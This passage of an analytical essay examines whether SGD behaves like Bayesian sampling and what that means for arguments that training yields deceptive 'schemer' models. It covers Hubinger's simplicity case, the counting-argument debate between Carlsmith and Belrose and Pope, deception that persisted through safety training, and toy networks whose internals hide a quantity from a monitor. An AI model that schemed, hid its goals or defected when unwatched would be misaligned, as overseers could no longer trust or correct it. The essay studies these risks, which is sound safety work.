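Even at the level of functions, the match between SGD and random sampling doesn't show that different runs converge. If half of all SGD runs produced a deceptive network and half an honest one, and random sampling gave the same split, the two distributions would match perfectly, but the outcome would still vary from run to run. In the MNIST experiments, different runs did end at many different labellings. The result supports the idea that one can predict the distribution of outcomes without following the training process, which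 is only part of what Hubinger means by low path dependence.

He then asks which kind of network a bias towards simplicity would favour, and compares three:

- The first has the developers' goal written into its weights.
- The second has a pointer to that goal, such as an instruction to find out what the developers want and do it.
- The third has some other long-term goal and works out that it should behave well for now.

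Hubinger assumes that all three need the same knowledge of the world and the same search procedure, so they differ only in how much information is needed to specify the goal. The deceptive network needs the least, because almost any long-term goal will do. It also needs more computation, so a bias towards fast algorithms would make it less likely. But he expects developers to move away from such a bias, because the smallest networks that fit their training data tend to generalise badly.

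This argument relies on counting mechanisms, grouped by the goal each one contains. The three networks would behave differently if a real opportunity to defect arose, so they compute different functions over all possible inputs. But they would give the same labels to test inputs like those in training, so they would count as one function in the experiments.

Hubinger says that the size of the simplicity gap between deceptive and honest networks matters a great deal, but he doesn't know how large it is. If simplicity favours deception by 10 bits, deceptive networks have about 1,000 times the prior probability of honest ones. At 10,000 bits, the ratio is about 10^3,010. A bias in SGD itself towards honest networks could offset much of a 10-bit gap but not a 10,000-bit one. On MNIST, the probabilities of labellings under SGD and Bayesian sampling match to within a factor of ten, which allows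 a deviation of about 3.3 bits for each labelling, but there is no corresponding figure for internal mechanisms.

### Path dependence inside the network

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, split path dependence into eight questions. Some are about behaviour, such as whether runs with different random seeds generalise alike. Others are about mechanism. For example, one network might store the fact that apples are red in two units of its third layer, while another stores it in an attention head (a component that moves information between words) in its second layer. They also ask whether one could predict which of two computational graphs that solve the same task training is more likely to produce, which is the question that function counts do not answer.

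Hebbar and Hubinger argue that if SGD is approximately a Bayesian sampler, developers might be able to design training so that it follows a chosen prior, such as one that penalises large circuits. SGD would have to approximate Bayesian sampling over mechanisms, not just functions, because such a prior distinguishes between two circuits that compute the same function. They don't claim that this condition holds, and they remain mostly agnostic about path dependence.

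A commenter on their post pointed out that one clear difference between runs is enough to show that training is path-dependent, while showing the opposite requires evidence that two networks are equivalent on practically all inputs. The commenter also expected path dependence to vary between training processes. That seems right, since the agreement on MNIST broke down when 20% of the labels were random.

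### Counting schemers

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines several arguments that training might produce deceptive models, which he calls schemers. Some concern the path that SGD takes, and he notes that these may be irrelevant if SGD in effect compares the finished models directly. Others rest on counting. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote two versions of the counting argument from his report:

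- In the strict version, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more schemers that earn high reward, and SGD should be expected to select one.
- In the hazy version, which Carlsmith finds more convincing, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer. Without a reason to think training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

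Neither version uses the SGD experiments as a premise. Both count possible goals, which are part of a mechanism.

Belrose and Pope respond with a parody. They consider a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data, and almost all of them give wrong answers for nearly all other pairs. Such networks do generalise to new sums, although the counting argument's logic implies that they should fail. Belrose and Pope conclude that we cannot infer that a type of network is likely just because there are more networks of that type. Alex Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, agrees and thinks the counting argument provides almost no evidence for scheming.

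The measured probabilities of MNIST labellings differ far too much for all functions that fit the data to be equally likely, which supports the parody. But the same measurements suggest that counting parameter settings, weighted by the initialisation distribution, does predict that networks will generalise.

Hubinger made a similar point in reply. He agreed that counting functions doesn't work, and said his argument concerned the many ways of implementing a function. His illustration used programs whose bits are chosen by coin flips. Suppose an aligned objective takes 20 bits to write down, while a deceptive one takes 12 bits to specify that it pursues something long-term and 15 more to specify what. Each deceptive objective is then 1/128 as likely as the aligned one, but there are 2^15, or 32,768, of them, so together they are 256 times as likely.

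The conclusion depends heavily on what else is on the list. Another commenter pointed out that a model might learn one of many objectives that are closely correlated with reward but involve no deception. If there were 1,000 of these at 20 bits each, they would be about four times as likely as all the deceptive ones together. Hubinger accepted that this complicates the argument. Belrose also objected that neural networks are nothing like the idealised computers in the example. Hubinger said he would happily count over a real network's parameters, but that we don't understand parameter space well enough.

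The two sides therefore disagree less than the title of Belrose and Pope's essay suggests. They still dispute how much of parameter space schemers occupy, which no experiment has measured. Carlsmith replies that ignorance doesn't make the possibility of scheming negligible. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it is natural to spread suspicion over all of them, even though no random process chose the culprit.

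*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a geometry problem to show why the choice of what to count matters. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the disc. The probability that a "random" mind is friendly is likewise undefined until we specify how the mind is chosen. The post still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers train real systems.

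The initialisation distribution removes this ambiguity for an untrained network, because the developers' code specifies how to draw the parameters. Each mechanism then has a definite probability, as the two XOR routes do. For a trained network, one also needs to know how far SGD departs from that distribution.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes a different Bayesian argument, based on singular learning theory. In that theory, the posterior can favor a simpler solution over a more accurate one. The paper warns that this could lead models to learn simple but dangerous solutions when developers try to teach them complex human values. Because the argument is about regions of parameter space, it can distinguish between mechanisms, but it depends on SGD following the posterior at that level too.

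### Does mechanism matter if behaviour agrees?

One could reply that none of this matters, because people care about what an AI system does, not how it does it. Belrose and Pope make a version of this argument about goals. They say that changing a system's goals would have no practical consequences if its behaviour stayed the same in every possible scenario.

This is correct when the function is fixed on every input the network will ever receive. For example, if a network will only ever receive the four XOR inputs, and nobody will alter it, Route A is as good as Route B.

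But Belrose and Pope also use a weaker condition, that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the scenarios they are likely to encounter. They say such systems are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. A deceptive network is dangerous because it could defect when it gets a real chance, an unlikely scenario that may never have come up in training. A small test set would almost certainly miss that scenario too, so the reply can't start from matching labellings.

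The reply also fails when people keep training a network. The summing networks L, whose hidden pair is (x1 + x2, x3), and R, whose hidden pair is (x1, x2 + x3), are an example. Suppose a developer wants the output for (1, 0, 0) to be 2 instead of 1, and takes one gradient step on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Input | Both networks before | L after the step | R after the step |
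|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both networks improve equally on the training example. But L's output for (0, 1, 0) also changes, because L processes x1 and x2 with the same hidden unit. The two networks' outputs matched on every input before this step, but now they differ.

Hubinger worries that if developers catch a model being deceptive and train it to stop, it may become more careful about when to defect instead of becoming honest. He expects this outcome because he thinks it requires a smaller change to the network. As evidence, he cites experiments in which his team trained deceptive behaviour into language models and then applied safety training. The deceptive reasoning persisted in large models but not in small ones. A critic objected that the team had put the deception there deliberately, so the result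 is weak evidence about deception that arises by itself. Hubinger conceded that it was too strong to say the experiments "disprove" the idea that training removes deception, but he still considered them the best evidence available.

What a monitor can detect also depends on the network's mechanism. Someone who wanted a warning whenever x1 + x2 was large could read the sum directly from L's first hidden unit. In R, the inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produce the same hidden values, although x1 + x2 is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so no monitor could recover the sum from R's hidden layer.

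Belrose and Pope could answer that the possible scenarios should include a network's behaviour after retraining. That would preserve their principle, but showing that two networks "behave the same" would then require far more evidence than matching outputs on a test set.

### From digit classifiers to language models

The arguments about deception concern systems that are far larger than the networks in the experiments and also differ in other ways, such as how many outputs they can produce. A language model that chooses one of 50,000 word fragments for each of 100 prompts has about 10^470 possible sets of answers, while a classifier that sorts 100 images into two classes has about 10^30.

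Language models also can't meet the requirement of zero training error, because the same words can have different continuations in different texts. A posterior that weights networks by their loss would avoid this problem, but it is uncertain whether SGD would match it. The closest test is perhaps the MNIST run with partly random labels, since its training labels were also partly unpredictable, and the match failed there.

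Developers also train language models in stages, first to predict text and then on human feedback or on tasks. The later stages start from an already trained network, so the relevant prior is no longer the distribution of random initial weights. The later stages matter here because Carlsmith is mainly concerned with goal-directed models trained on long and varied tasks, and Hubinger considers deception less likely in a model that has only learned to predict text.

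As of October 2026, there seems to be no published comparison of P_SGD(f|S) and P_B(f|S) for a large language model. Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimate for Pythia 31M comes closest on the posterior side, but it covers only the region around one trained network. On the SGD side, a commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post suggested comparing runs of GPT-2. Stanford researchers had released five runs with different random seeds at each of two sizes. Five runs could show that training sometimes ends in different places, but they are too few to measure frequencies below one in five.
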